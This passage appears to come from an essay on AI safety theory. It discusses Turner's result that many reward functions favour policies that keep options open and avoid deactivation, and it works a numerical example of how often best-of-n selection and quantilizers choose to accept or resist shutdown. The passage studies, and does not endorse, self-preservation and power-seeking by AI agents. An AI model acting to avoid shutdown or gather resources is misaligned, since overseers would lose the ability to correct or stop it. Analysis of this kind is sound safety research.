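Even moderate selection might favour outcomes in which a system gains resources or avoids shutdown. Turner's (2022) doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids deactivation. A later chapter extends this result beyond perfect optimizers to *retargetable* decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters.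 The proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking increases with the power at stake. Best-of-n and quantilizers fit this description, since a different reward model redirects them to different outputs.

Suppose an agent faces four equally likely outcomes under the base policy, one in which it accepts shutdown and three in which it stays on. If shutdown scores highest, best-of-10 chooses it 94% of the time. If shutdown scores second, best-of-10 chooses it about 5.5% of the time, and even less often if it scores third or fourth. Shutdown isn't first in three quarters of all possible rankings, and in those rankings best-of-10 nearly always keeps the agent running, as does a quantilizer that takes the top quarter.

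Averaged over all rankings, however, best-of-10 chooses to stay on 75% of the time, as often as the base policy does. Turner's result is about tendencies across many possible objectives, and here the tendency comes entirely from the three-to-one split in the base distribution. Reducing n from 10 to 2 would not change this average. If the base policy instead accepts shutdown in all but one case in a million, best-of-10 resists at most once in 100,000 cases under any objective.
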